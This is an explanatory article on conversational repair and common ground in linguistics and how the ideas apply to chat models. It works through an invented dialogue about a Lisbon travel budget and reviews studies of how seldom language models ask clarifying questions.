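# Conversational repair and the buildup of uncorrected errors in long AI dialogues

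## How people build shared understanding, and how a chat model reads a conversation

Conversational repair is how people deal with problems in speaking, hearing or understanding as they talk. For example, a listener says "Sorry?" and the speaker repeats the sentence, or a speaker gets an odd answer and replies, "No, I meant the other one." Repair happens constantly in ordinary talk, usually within a turn or two of the problem, and it stops small misunderstandings from becoming large ones. Chat models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, also hold long conversations, but they repair misunderstandings rarely and unevenly. A wrong guess in an early reply can go uncorrected and affect many later replies.

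In this invented example of six turns, each turn consists of a user message and the model's reply. A user writes: "Three of us are going to Lisbon for four days in May and we've got 600 euros. Can you plan it?" The friends have already bought their flights, and the user means 600 euros each. The model plans for 600 euros in all, or 50 euros per person per day, with dormitory beds and supermarket breakfasts. The user finds this a little frugal but supposes that Lisbon must be expensive, and carries on. At turn 2, the user asks for somewhere nearer the river, and the model suggests more dormitories. At turn 3, it suggests a picnic for Saturday's dinner, and at turn 4 it recommends museums with free entry. At turn 5, the user asks for the whole plan as a table. Its bottom line is "Total: 600 euros", which matches the figure the user has in mind. At turn 6, the user asks about a guided day trip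 to Sintra, a town of palaces outside the city, which costs 70 euros a head. The model replies that the trip would take 210 of the 600 euros, more than a third of the budget, and recommends going by train without a guide. The friends actually have 1,800 euros, so the guided trip would take less than an eighth of their budget.

The arithmetic in all six replies is correct, but "600 euros" was ambiguous. One short question at turn 1 ("each, or between you?") would have clarified it.

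### Common ground

The psychologist Herbert Clark describes talk as something people do together. *Using Language* (Clark, 1996) compares it to a waltz, because two dancers who perform the same steps in separate rooms are not waltzing. Partners in a joint action need information that each can count on the other to have, which Clark calls common ground. Clark's encyclopedia entry *Common Ground* (2025) defines it as everything that the members of a group know, believe, perceive or assume and also take one another to share. For two people in conversation, it includes their language, their surroundings and everything they have said to each other so far.

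Shared understanding requires more than two people happening to believe the same thing. Suppose Ken and Maggy agree to meet at the British Museum at noon. On Clark's account, each of them must accept a statement *x* with two parts: that both of them expect to meet there at noon, and that *x* itself is true. This self-reference replaces an endless series (Ken knows that Maggy knows that Ken knows, and so on) that no mind could hold.

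A different formulation, which goes back to the philosopher David Lewis, includes the evidence. A proposition *p* is common ground in a group if there is some basis *b* such that:

1. everyone in the group has information that *b* holds;
2. *b* indicates to everyone that everyone has that information;
3. *b* indicates to everyone that *p*.

For Ken and Maggy, the basis *b* is the conversation in which they made their plan. *Common ground* (Clark, 1996) argues that this version comes closest to what people have in their heads, because people can usually point to the basis for what they believe they share.

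Bases differ in quality. In Clark's running example, a father and son look at a shell together on a beach. The scene gives them both excellent evidence that there is a shell between them, but poor evidence that the shell is six years old. Similarly, the Lisbon message is an excellent basis for the figure of 600 but a poor one for "each".

People can also be wrong about what is common ground without knowing it, because each person has only a belief about what they share. The father may believe they both take the thing in his hand for a snail shell, while the son believes they both take it for a conch. The mismatch stays hidden until the father later asks what his son thought of the snail shell, and the son says, "What snail shell?" In the Lisbon dialogue, nobody ever asks a question that would reveal the mismatch.

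### A score that each turn updates

Lewis (1979), in *Scorekeeping in a Language Game*, describes how common ground changes from turn to turn by comparing a conversation to a baseball game. Lewis takes a baseball score to include the inning, strikes, balls and outs as well as the runs. A conversation's score includes the propositions that the speakers presuppose and a ranking of how salient various things are, which settles which cat "the cat" refers to. Just as a baseball score depends on the earlier score and what the players have done since, a conversation's earlier score and what has been said since together determine its later score, or at least narrow it down.

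Conversational score differs from baseball score in that it tends to shift so that whatever someone just said becomes acceptable. A batter who walks to first base after three balls has broken the rules, and walking does not create a fourth ball. But if a speaker says "All Fred's children are asleep" to listeners who didn't know Fred had children, they ordinarily start taking it for granted that he does. Lewis calls this accommodation. It has limits and happens only if nobody objects.

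Accommodation is efficient, but it can also let mistakes in. The phrase "50 euros per person per day" in the first Lisbon reply makes sense only if the 600 euros cover all three travellers. The user did not notice this assumption and so did not object, but every later reply treated it as agreed.

### Grounding: making sure it was understood

In *Contributing to Discourse*, Clark and Schaefer (1989) say that most theories of discourse at the time assumed that the content of an utterance enters common ground automatically, or does so unless there is evidence to the contrary. In their counterexample, Ann tells Bob "She's leaving", meaning that Connie is leaving her job. Bob might mishear this as "She's sleeping", think Ann means Diane, or think that Connie is leaving her husband. In each case, Ann and Bob come to hold different beliefs about their common ground, which leads to further differences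 later.

People therefore do extra work, which Clark and Schaefer call grounding. They aim to meet the grounding criterion, where speaker and listeners mutually believe that the listeners have understood what the speaker meant "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". How much understanding is sufficient depends on the purpose. Someone taking down a credit card number needs every digit, but people gossiping about the neighbours don't need perfect understanding.

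In this model, each contribution to a conversation has two phases. In the presentation phase, the speaker puts forward an utterance for the other person to consider. In the acceptance phase, the other person gives evidence of having understood it, and the speaker takes that evidence as good enough. Clark and Schaefer take an example from the London-Lund corpus, a collection of recorded British conversations. One man asks another, "how much does Norman get off". The other says "pardon", hears the question again, and answers "oh, only Friday and Monday". The first man says "m" and they move on. He had succeeded in asking his question only once he got a fitting answer and let it stand. If the answer had been a sum of money, he would have known that something had gone wrong. The two can therefore confirm acceptance only in hindsight, and the reply to an utterance is also a test of whether it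 was understood.

Clark and Schaefer list five kinds of evidence of understanding a listener can give, roughly from weakest to strongest. The right-hand column below applies them to turn 1 of the Lisbon dialogue.

| Evidence | In human talk | At turn 1 in Lisbon |
|---|---|---|
| Continued attention | Keeps looking and listening | No equivalent in typed chat |
| Relevant next contribution | Answers the question | Produces a plan |
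| Acknowledgement | "Uh huh", a nod | "Sure, happy to help" |
| Demonstration | Paraphrases what the speaker meant | "So that's 600 euros between the three of you?" |
| Display | Repeats the words verbatim | "Three people, four days, 600 euros" |

The ranking is only rough because a verbatim display confirms only the wording. That is what matters with a telephone number, but in the Lisbon case, repeating "600 euros" would have left the misunderstanding in place, whereas a paraphrase would have exposed it.

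If every piece of evidence needed evidence of its own, nobody would ever finish a contribution. Clark and Schaefer propose that people avoid this by expecting each piece to be weaker than the one it accepts. In one of their examples, a speaker gives a book number, "F six two". The partner repeats it, the speaker says "yes", and the partner moves on with "thanks very much". Most acceptance ends this way, with a relevant next step or continued attention. This takes little effort and usually works. By ordinary human standards, then, a user who simply asks the next question has accepted the previous reply.

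### Sharing the effort

Speakers often do not say exactly what they mean the first time. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, explain this with the principle of least collaborative effort, which Clark had earlier proposed with Deanna Wilkes-Gibbs. People try to minimise the work that both of them do, from the start of a contribution until they have both accepted it. Speakers are short of time, make mistakes, and often do not know what the listener knows, so it can take less work to say something provisional and let the other person help. This differs from the traditional idea that a speaker should produce a complete and correct utterance that the listener will understand at once. In one example from the corpus, a speaker mentions "a man called Annegra?" with a questioning tone, the partner supplies "Allegra", and the speaker takes up the name and continues the story.

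The Lisbon request seems to save effort in the same way, by being short and leaving things out. That would be sensible between friends, because a friend in doubt would ask. If the partner seldom asks, leaving things out saves effort at turn 1 but causes trouble at turn 6.

The way of reaching understanding that takes the least effort depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan compare seven media, from face-to-face talk to letters, by what each allows, such as seeing the other person, rereading old messages, or revising a message before sending it. People on the telephone cannot nod to show they have understood. Clark and Schaefer cite Anna-Brita Stenström's analysis of the London-Lund corpus, in which questioners followed an answer with something like "m" 50 per cent of the time on the telephone and 36 per cent face to face. Typed chat with a model falls between email and the keyboard conferencing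 of the 1980s. The user can scroll back and can reword a message before sending it, but cannot show understanding or confusion with an "mm" or a frown halfway through a reply. Clark and Brennan also note that people try to do more in each turn when changing speakers takes more effort. A model's reply often runs to several hundred words, and by the time the Lisbon user could respond, the model had already based a four-day plan on its guess about the budget.

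They also argue that speakers do well to fix faults as soon as possible, because a failure to understand one utterance is likely to undermine the next, so faults "tend to snowball". They made this observation about people, long before chat models existed.

### What a chat model has instead

Clark (2025) suggests that people treat a chatbot as a real but unusual conversational partner, one with no biography and no membership in the communities that strangers normally use to judge what knowledge they share. A physicist who meets another physicist knows what needs no explaining, but has to wonder when talking to a chatbot. Current models know a great deal of physics, so the problem is now less a lack of knowledge than the physicist's lack of grounds for assuming it.

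The mechanism by which a model produces a reply is a separate matter. A language model is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words) and gives a probability for each possible next token. To write a reply, the software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence, and repeats. In a chat, the sequence begins with the whole transcript: any instructions from the company running the service, then the user's messages and the model's own replies in order, with markers between them to show whose is whose. Write $s$ for the instructions, $u_i$ for the user's *i*-th message and $r_i$ for the model's *i*-th reply. The model then draws its sixth reply from the distribution

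$$P(r_6 \mid s, u_1, r_1, u_2, r_2, \dots, u_5, r_5, u_6).$$

Everything to the right of the bar is input, including the model's first five replies as well as the user's messages. The model therefore computes its answer about Sintra partly from its own earlier guess that the 600 euros were for the whole group. This is how an error in one reply can influence later ones, an effect that later sections call carry-over.

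By default, only the transcript carries the state of the conversation forward. The network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, stay fixed while people chat with it. Servers usually store intermediate calculations to save time, but those derive from the same text. There is no scoreboard in Lewis's sense, with an entry such as "budget is 600 in total, assumed, not confirmed". The network may well form some internal estimate of what the two parties have settled, but it has to get that estimate from the transcript, which shows what each side wrote but not which parts were guesses. A human travel agent who guessed at the budget might remember guessing.

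Many products give the model more to read than the conversation itself. Some save facts about the user between conversations, and agents that work on long tasks often write notes to a file. Many models also generate reasoning before they answer, which becomes more text for them to read. All of this text is only as reliable as the information it was based on. A note that reads "Budget: 600 euros total" makes the Lisbon error look more settled than it was. And if the reasoning at turn 1 raised the possibility of 600 each, but the software drops that reasoning before turn 2, the model no longer has a record of that doubt.

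A model can handle only a limited amount of text at once, including the reply it is writing. This limit, measured in tokens, is called the *context window*. When a conversation exceeds it, the software has to cut or summarise the older parts.

Whether a model replies "each, or between you?" depends largely on its training. Developers first train a network to predict the next token in a vast body of text, then turn it into an assistant with further training. In *supervised fine-tuning*, they give it example conversations and adjust its weights to make the example replies more probable. In *preference training*, people or other models compare alternative replies to the same message, and developers adjust the weights to favour the preferred kind. In *reinforcement learning*, the model generates replies or whole dialogues, each receives a numerical score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring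 behaviour more probable. These methods overlap, since preference training often uses reinforcement learning with rewards from a second network trained on the comparisons.

None of these methods favours or discourages repair in itself. Their effect on repair depends largely on how much of the conversation is judged or scored. Someone comparing two first replies to the Lisbon request, a finished four-day plan and a question about the budget, cannot see what would happen at turn 6.

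## Conversational repair: its parts, who starts it and when

The standard account of how people fix misunderstandings comes from conversation analysis, which studies recordings of everyday talk in detail, down to the length of the pauses. In *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977), Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks used a large collection of tapes to work out what a repair consists of, who does each part, and when.

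### Repair is broader than correction

They use the word "repair" because people often fix talk that has no mistake in it. One speaker on the tapes says "the bell r-", stops, and says "the doorbell rang" instead. Another says "a girl named", cannot find the name, and after a pause says "Karen". Neither had said anything false. People also let real mistakes go. When a saleswoman describes two perfumes with a singular verb, her customer just says "uh huh". Correction, which replaces an error with the right thing, is only one kind of repair. The Lisbon message needed repair but not correction, since the friends really did have 600 euros each.

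Every repair has a *trouble source*, the word, phrase or turn that a speaker treats as the problem. *Initiation* signals that there is a problem, and *completion* solves it. Schegloff and colleagues argue that anything can be a trouble source, so an analyst finds one by looking for what speakers stop to fix rather than for errors.

People don't always complete the repairs they start. On one tape, Roger asks "What do you think?", Ken says "Hm?" after two seconds of silence, and Roger says "Forget it." Most face-to-face repairs succeed quickly, but written ones often don't. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* found that users of the discussion site widely initiated repairs but often left them uncompleted.

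### Who starts and who finishes

The person who signals the problem may not be the one who solves it. In the terminology of conversation analysis, "self" is whoever produced the trouble source and "other" is anyone else, which gives four types. The examples come from the 1977 paper, in ordinary spelling:

- **Self-initiated self-repair.** A speaker mentions the people who "were gone this year, I mean this quarter".
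- **Other-initiated self-repair.** Dan has just said that Al is here today. Roger asks "He is?", and Dan replies "Well, he was."
- **Self-initiated other-repair.** A speaker says he can't think of Mr Watts's first name, and the listener supplies "Dan Watts".
- **Other-initiated other-repair.** A speaker says some classmates were "playing around" in the gym. The listener offers "fooling around", and the speaker accepts it.

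Self-repair is by far the most common outcome, and Schegloff and colleagues call this a preference for self-correction. Albert and de Ruiter (2018) point out in *Repair* that "preference" here refers to a pattern in how people organise talk, not to what they like or want.

Self-repair is common partly because speakers get the first chance to fix their own words, and they usually take it and succeed before anyone else can speak. Since this timing alone would make self-repair common, listeners' behavior is better evidence that people prefer it. When listeners get their chance, they mostly point to the problem and leave the speaker to fix it, even when they know the answer. In one recording, three children are playing tag in the water and Steven counts "six, eleven, eight, nine, ten". Susan asks "Eleven? Eight, nine, ten?" Steven says it again, Nancy asks "Eleven?", and Steven finally says "Seven".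 Neither Susan nor Nancy says the missing number, though both evidently know it.

Listeners also tend to wait a moment before they signal a problem, which gives the speaker another chance to fix it. Albert and de Ruiter cite measurements by Kobin Kendrick in which these turns came 400 to 600 milliseconds slower than ordinary changes of speaker, which take 100 to 300 milliseconds. But they also cite findings that outright corrections often come without the long delay. Listeners seem to wait more when they ask about a problem than when they correct one.

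Listeners in the 1977 data soften many of their corrections, as in "Quail, I think" or "You mean narrow?" Schegloff and colleagues suggest that listeners rarely correct speakers because a listener who understands a turn well enough to correct it also understands it well enough to answer it, and normally just answers. They note one apparent exception, parents talking to young children, but have only limited data on it.

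The 1977 paper argues from many individual cases but does not count them. Its evidence is all in English, but *The Preference for Self-Correction in a Tai Conversational Corpus* (Moerman, 1977) found repair organised in the same way in conversations in three Tai dialects.

### Five places to start a repair

The possible starting points come in a fixed order. Suppose the Lisbon traveller had gone to a human travel agent and said, "There are three of us and we've got 600 euros." Here a turn means one person's contribution, so the traveller's remark and the agent's answer are two turns. The trouble source is "600 euros", and either of them could begin to repair it at these points:

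1. **In the same turn.** The traveller notices halfway through and says "we've got 600 euros, 600 each, for four days".
2. **In the gap after the turn.** The traveller finishes, the agent has not yet begun, and the traveller adds "Each, I mean."
3. **In the next turn.** The agent asks "Each, or between you?", and the traveller answers.
4. **In the third turn.** The agent says "Mm hm", and the traveller then adds "That's 600 each."
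5. **In third position.** The agent says "Then I'd look at dormitories", and the traveller replies "No, I don't mean 600 between us, I mean 600 each."

The last two are easy to confuse, because in both cases the traveller speaks, the agent speaks, and the traveller then makes the repair. They differ in whether the agent's words prompted it. Schegloff's *Third Turn Repair* gives the example of a speaker who says that someone is going to make "his own paintings", hears "mm hm", and goes on "or I mean his own frames". The "mm hm" revealed no misunderstanding. The speaker was fixing a slip and the listener happened to make a sound first, so this is really a repair in the gap that came slightly late. In third position, by contrast, the traveller learns from the agent's remark about dormitories that something has gone wrong.

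The wording often differs too. In third-turn repair, a speaker may reject their own words, as in "well, not today, maybe yesterday", whereas in third-position repair, the speaker rejects what the listener took them to mean.

### The last line of defence

Schegloff's *Repair after Next Turn* (1992) describes third-position repair, along with a rarer kind that comes one step later, as the last defence of mutual understanding that conversation regularly provides. By that point, the speaker has not corrected the original words and the listener has seen no reason to question them. Both believe they understand each other, and only the listener's reply can reveal that they don't.

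These repairs have up to four parts, nearly always in the same order. The speaker says "No", accepts any apology or excuse in the reply, rejects the wrong reading ("I don't mean X"), and gives the right one ("I mean Y"). In a recording from a civil defence headquarters, a press officer asks an engineer which ones are closed and which are open. He starts pointing out shelters. She says she means the roads, he says "Oh!", and he begins a new answer with "Broadway". The repair gave him a second chance to answer the same question, and his new answer took the place of the old one. (In a chat with a model, the old answer also stays in the transcript.)

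In fourth-position repair, which is rarer, the listener realises that they misunderstood. If the traveller had answered the suggestion of dormitories with "Is there really nothing better for 1,800?", the agent might have said "Oh, you meant 600 each." Schegloff had only a handful of such cases and treats them with caution. After fourth position, conversation has no regular place for catching the problem, which comes up again only if the subject does. Ekberg, in *Addressing a Source of Trouble Outside of the Repair Space*, analyses a rare case in which a speaker explained the trouble afterwards.

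Third-position repair can come long after the trouble source, because any later reply that takes up the earlier remark gives the speaker a new chance to correct a misunderstanding. One caller to a radio programme says that suburban teenagers "rob" for something to do. A page and a half of transcript later, the host mentions a "kid who robs a store", and the caller explains that he meant things like breaking school windows. The Lisbon user had a similar chance at the end of the chat, when the model compared the cost of the Sintra trip with a budget of 600 euros. The user could still have corrected the model by saying "No, 600 each", but by then it had written six replies based on the wrong budget.

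Schegloff observes that to use third position, speakers must understand the reply well enough to see that it rests on a misunderstanding, and which one. The Lisbon user didn't see this because they attributed the cheap dormitories to the city being expensive. Even people who do notice a misunderstanding sometimes let it pass.

A radio phone-in from the late 1960s shows what can happen when speakers miss every chance to repair a misunderstanding. The host and a caller were discussing American troops in both Korea and Vietnam, and each kept saying "there". The caller said the troops were there under the United Nations, meaning Korea. The host thought he meant Vietnam, asked where he had got "that cockeyed idea", and told him to check his facts. By the end they were nearly shouting. They discovered that they had been talking about different countries only after the caller checked an almanac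 and rang back. The host apologised. Schegloff notes that the phone-in format gave them this second chance, and that otherwise they might never have spoken again. Each had readily put the other's strange replies down to ignorance or bad temper, so neither looked for a misunderstanding.

### How often listeners ask, and how

Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015), in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, tested part of this account in twelve languages from eight language families, including Mandarin, Russian, Siwu (spoken in Ghana) and Argentine Sign Language. They filmed relaxed conversations between relatives and friends and counted the repairs that listeners initiated. They found 2,053 in 48.5 hours, about one every 1.4 minutes. This count excludes repairs that speakers initiated themselves.

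In every language, listeners relied mainly on the same three formats, which together made up 92 per cent of cases on average. The right-hand column gives versions the travel agent could have used.

| Format | What it tells the speaker | Example | Lisbon version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open request | There is a problem somewhere | "Huh?" | "Sorry?" |
| Restricted request | Which part is the problem | "Who?" | "How much each?" |
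| Restricted offer | What the listener thinks the speaker said or meant | "She had a boy?" | "600 between the three of you?" |

"Huh?" takes the listener the least effort, but the speaker then has to work out what went wrong and often has to repeat everything. A restricted offer takes the listener more effort, but the speaker may only need to answer "yes". Listeners don't always say "Huh?", so saving themselves effort can't be their only aim.

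Dingemanse and colleagues found that listeners choose the most specific repair request they can manage. In their statistical model, the chance that a listener used an open request, such as "Huh?", was 39 per cent under good conditions. It rose to 78 per cent when there was noise during the utterance that needed repair, and to 76 per cent when people talked over each other or the listener was busy with something else. Listeners said "Huh?" mainly when they had probably missed too much to ask anything more precise. When an open request failed to solve the problem, the chance that the next attempt would also be open fell to about 17 per cent. These conditions affected people's choices in the same way in all twelve languages studied.

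Listeners' extra effort also keeps the total work of repair low for the pair. On average, the two turns of a repair, the signal and the solution, were together about as long as the turn they fixed. This fits the principle of least collaborative effort.

One repair every 1.4 minutes is a poor target for chat models because that rate comes from casual talk, where some of the trouble is caused by noise and overlapping speech, which typed messages don't have. The preference for specific formats is a better guide. A model has received every word of the Lisbon message, so it has little reason to ask the equivalent of "Huh?" and could instead ask "600 between the three of you?"

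### When a partner's self-repairs become visible

Repair may also help people build shared ways of talking. Mills and Redeker (2023), in *Self-Repair Increases Referential Coordination*, studied pairs of Dutch-speaking students in separate rooms who solved mazes together by typed chat. To open the gates in their own maze, players had to guide their partner onto a switch the partner couldn't see, so they had to describe locations repeatedly. People usually start this game with phrases like "the sticking out part". The best-coordinated pairs end up using coordinates such as "row 3 column 4", which are quicker but work only if both partners count from the same corner.

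The experimenters used software to reveal self-repairs that players made before sending a message. If a player typed "On the top square" and changed it to "On the top row", the software could show the partner "On the top square umm I meant row". The sender did not see this version. The software did this for 33 pairs, and another 24 chatted normally.

The pairs who saw each other's edits used coordinates in more of their turns, with an estimated probability of 0.34 per turn against 0.02 for the other pairs. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.036), but the estimates are imprecise, with 95 per cent confidence intervals of 0.07 to 0.77 and 0.00 to 0.18. The pairs who saw edits also solved fewer mazes and needed more messages, about 98 against 81 over the first six mazes. "Coordination" in the paper's title therefore refers to how pairs described locations, not how well they played.

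Mills and Redeker offer several explanations that their experiment cannot separate. The deleted words may have shown how the partner was counting, for example when someone changed "left" to "right". The "umm" may have made the partner seem unsure and so encouraged more careful descriptions. The software also exposed typing errors, which made some messages hard to read and may have slowed the pairs down.

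They also describe two earlier maze experiments by Mills, Patrick Healey and others. Players used fewer coordinates when the software inserted fake queries such as "huh?". They used more when it made real queries sound more serious, such as by changing "3rd?" to "what?", with no discernible effect on their success. These results suggest that a signal of trouble helps people develop a shared system when the trouble is real, but can set them back when it is not.

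### The same types in a chat with a model

Researchers have begun to apply this framework to language models. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude* (2026) uses the four types and separates repair in the next turn from repair in third position. *Trace Mutation in Human-LLM Dialogue* (2026) describes the three positions for a chat: an instruction, a response that shows how the other party understood it, and a chance to correct that understanding.

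Schegloff offers his account for ordinary conversation and expects repair to work differently where people take turns differently. He cites research by Graham Button that found no third-position repair in job interviews. In typed chat, the model normally starts its reply as soon as the user sends a message, which leaves no gap for the user to add a correction such as "Each, I mean." The model also rarely replies with just "mm hm", so there is little room for third-turn repair. A user who misses a problem while typing therefore depends on the model to ask about it, or on noticing it in the model's reply. People may also be less inclined to initiate repair with a model. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) cites a 2016 study by Corti and Gillespie in which people initiated repair less often when they knew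 they were addressing an artificial agent.

Either side can produce the trouble source, so each type has two versions in a chat. The examples below are invented.

| Type of repair | Trouble source in the user's message | Trouble source in the model's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Self-initiated self-repair, same turn | The user writes "600 euros, I mean 600 each" | The model writes "That's a Thursday. Sorry, a Friday" |
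| Self-initiated self-repair, third position | The model plans for 600 in total, and the user writes "No, I meant 600 each" | The model recommends "the tower", the user asks about its rooms, and the model explains that it meant a monument, not a hotel |
| Self-initiated other-repair | The user can't remember the name of the town with the palaces, and the model supplies "Sintra" | The model says it may have the wrong flight date, and the user supplies the right one |
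| Other-initiated self-repair | The model asks "Each, or between you?", and the user answers | The user asks "Are you sure?", and the model checks and corrects its answer |
| Other-initiated other-repair | The user writes "Saturday the 14th", and the model points out that the 14th is a Thursday | The user tells the model that a museum closes on Mondays, not Tuesdays |

To place a message in this table, we first have to decide which turn is the trouble source. Suppose a user asks for "a script to sort this table" and the model writes one in Python. The user might reply "Are you sure?" or "No, I meant JavaScript." Both replies come right after the model's answer and sound like objections, but they have different trouble sources. For "Are you sure?", the trouble source is the model's answer, so the user is the "other" and initiates repair in the next turn. For "No, I meant JavaScript", the trouble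 source is the word "script" in the user's own request, so the user is the "self" and repairs, in third position, how the model took that word.

Users are the authority on what they meant, so after "No, I meant JavaScript" the model should accept the repair and write a new script. "Are you sure?" leaves open whether anything is wrong. If the answer was right, the model should confirm it, as people do. On one of the 1977 tapes, a speaker mentions the president "as a teacher", the listener asks "As a teacher?", and the speaker says "Yes." A message like "No, JavaScript can't sort tables" corrects the model on a matter of fact, and the user could be mistaken.

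The design paper *A Multimodal GUI Architecture for Interfacing with LLM-Based Conversational Assistants* (2025) argues that the distinction between self-repair and other-repair hardly matters to a speech assistant. If a user says "Transfer 50 euros to Robert" and then "No 40", the assistant should change the amount to 40, whether the user misspoke or the assistant misheard. This is right for a bank transfer, because the user decides the amount, but not for questions of fact, where a model that treats every "No" as "I meant something else" will give up correct answers.

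## Repair a model starts: questions to the user and corrections of itself

A chat model can start a repair by asking about the user's message, as in "600 each, or between you?", or by fixing something in its own reply. In published tests, models have asked very few questions, even when they could identify a request as ambiguous. Many have also left errors uncorrected in their own text that they would correct in a user's. Models that write out reasoning before they answer mostly avoid the second problem, but the evidence is mixed on whether they ask more questions.

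### Questions in simulated conversations

Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) made an early comparison between models and people in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*. They used written conversations in which one person, the expert, gives emotional support, teaches English or appeals for donations to charity. They gave GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, the conversation up to each of the expert's messages and told it to play the expert. They could then compare its message with the one the person wrote.

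They counted three "grounding acts":

- **Clarifying questions** check what the other person meant. When a student says she is "like the president or mayor" of her class, the teacher asks, "Oh, like a head girl?"
- **Follow-up questions** ask for more about something the speaker has already understood, as in "Are you happy about the new position?"
- **Acknowledgments** are messages that only signal understanding, such as "I see."

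Of these, only a clarifying question starts a repair. The table gives the percentage of expert messages that contained each act.

| Conversations | Expert | Clarifying question | Follow-up question | Acknowledgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | Person | 3.1 | 27.9 | 12.9 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 0.0 | 10.8 | 1.1 |
| English lessons | Person | 3.8 | 12.0 | 16.6 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 0.6 | 11.6 | 5.7 |
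| Charity appeals | Person | 0.3 | 8.2 | 6.1 |
| | GPT-3.5 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

The paper's headline figure is that the model's messages were 77.5 per cent less likely than people's to contain a grounding act. This is the average of the falls for the three acts, so it is a weaker measure of repair than it seems. In a sample of 160 cases where a person used one of the acts and the model did not, the model most often omitted an expression of empathy (44 per cent), and only about 17 per cent of the omissions were clarifying questions. GPT-3.5 asked almost no clarifying questions, though people rarely asked them either.

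Shaikh and colleagues also checked whether the model used these acts at the same points as people. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two sources agree no more often than chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. For clarifying questions, kappa was close to 0. Agreement among people was also imperfect. When therapists and counsellors independently wrote the next message for 50 points in the emotional support conversations, kappa was 0.36 for follow-up questions and 0.48 for clarifying questions, though the second figure is based on only four questions.

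### Which stage of training is responsible

The training procedure may explain why some models ask fewer follow-up questions than people do. Among older OpenAI models, a version of GPT-3.5 trained with an earlier procedure asked them in 29 per cent of its emotional support messages, about as often as people. The ChatGPT version did so in 11 per cent and GPT-4 in 12 per cent.

Since OpenAI does not publish its training methods, the researchers trained a small open model, Mistral 7B, themselves. They first gave it supervised fine-tuning, then a form of preference training called direct preference optimisation (DPO). These are the results for emotional support:

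| Act | People (%) | After fine-tuning (%) | After DPO (%) | Kappa with people, before and after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying question | 3.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.12, then 0.10 |
| Follow-up question | 27.9 | 20.0 | 16.0 | 0.18, then 0.15 |
| Acknowledgment | 12.9 | 12.1 | 19.1 | 0.27, then 0.19 |

Preference training made follow-up questions rarer and acknowledgments more common. Clarifying questions were too rare at both stages to show a trend. Agreement with people about when to use each act fell for all three. Across the ten versions that the researchers saved during preference training, agreement fell as training went on, with correlations of −0.70 to −0.89. They found no such trend during fine-tuning.

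They also tested versions of Llama 7B that another group had trained on human feedback. Follow-up questions fell from 15.2 per cent to 11.2 per cent with DPO and to 12.1 per cent with a reinforcement learning method. Clarifying questions hardly changed, from 2.2 per cent to 2.1 per cent with DPO and 2.6 per cent with reinforcement learning. The paper concludes that preference training "erodes" grounding. Its results support this for follow-up questions and timing, but not for how often models ask clarifying questions.

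The training data may explain why follow-up questions became rarer. In UltraFeedback, the preference data used for Mistral, 13.8 per cent of preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4 per cent of rejected ones. Training on these preferences makes questions slightly less likely, even when one would have helped later in the conversation.

### Questions in real conversations

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examined real conversations between people and models, taken from WildChat, a public collection of chats with OpenAI models, and from Microsoft's Bing Chat logs. For comparison, it used MultiWOZ, a dataset in which a person plays the assistant and helps with tasks such as booking hotels and restaurants.

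They sorted messages into three groups:

- **Advancing** messages treat what came before as understood. Examples are the expected next step, an acknowledgment or a follow-up such as "Can you make it longer?"
- **Disambiguating** messages deal with uncertainty. The speaker either asks a clarifying question or "overresponds", giving more than the other person asked for.
- **Addressing** messages respond to something that has gone wrong. The user corrects the misunderstanding, puts the request in other words, or abandons the session and starts again.

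The paper uses "repair" only for direct corrections, such as "I meant do it in JavaScript, not Python," which conversation analysts call third-position repair. They would also count many of the reworded requests as repair.

| | Chats with a model | Chats with a human assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Users' turns that clarify | 6% | 3% |
| Assistants' turns that clarify | 2% | 2% |
| Users' follow-ups for each one by the assistant | 15.6 | 1.7 |
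| Assistants' turns that overrespond | 45% | 5% |
| Users' turns that correct or reword | 23% | 7% |

Models clarified a third as often as their users, a gap the paper emphasises, but the human assistants also clarified in only 2 per cent of turns. The human assistants asked far more follow-up questions than the models and, unlike them, rarely gave more than the user wanted. Their users had to correct or reword much less, but the tasks also differed, so the assistants' behaviour may not explain the whole difference.

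The two kinds of question are also hard to tell apart. If a hotel guest wants "somewhere cheap" and the assistant asks "Under 50 pounds?", the question clarifies "cheap" but also gathers a new detail. Much of the early disagreement among the people who hand-labelled a sample was about this distinction. GPT-4o-mini then labelled the full data. It was less accurate on clarifying questions than on most other acts, with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.67, and the test sample contained only seven clarifying questions. The large gap in follow-up questions is therefore firmer evidence than the small differences in clarifying questions.

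The 23 per cent in the last row is the sum of the rates for direct corrections and rewording, but the paper is inconsistent about which rate is which. It first gives 18 per cent for direct corrections and 5 per cent for rewording. It then reports that 10.7 per cent of WildChat sessions restarted a session from the previous half hour, and says that this exceeds the rate of repair, which would be true only if direct corrections were the 5 per cent.

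Overresponding can substitute for a question. In the Lisbon case, the model could have written one plan for 600 euros in total and another for 600 each. The user would have seen which one fitted, but would have had to read twice as much. Most of the extra material in real replies probably addresses the ambiguity less directly, because a model that has not noticed an ambiguity cannot write an answer for each reading.

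### Do failures lead to more failures?

Problems in these conversations came in clusters. In WildChat, a user's turn had a 0.12 chance of being an addressing message, and a 0.30 chance if the user's previous turn had also been one. Shaikh and colleagues describe this as failures compounding.

The same figures could arise without one failure causing another. Suppose 40 per cent of conversations involve tasks the model handles badly, and each user turn in them has a 30 per cent chance of being a correction, regardless of what came before. In the other 60 per cent, users never correct anything. Then 12 per cent of all turns are corrections, and the chance of a correction right after another one is 30 per cent, as in WildChat. Real conversations don't divide this neatly, but they do vary in difficulty, and some users complain more readily than others.

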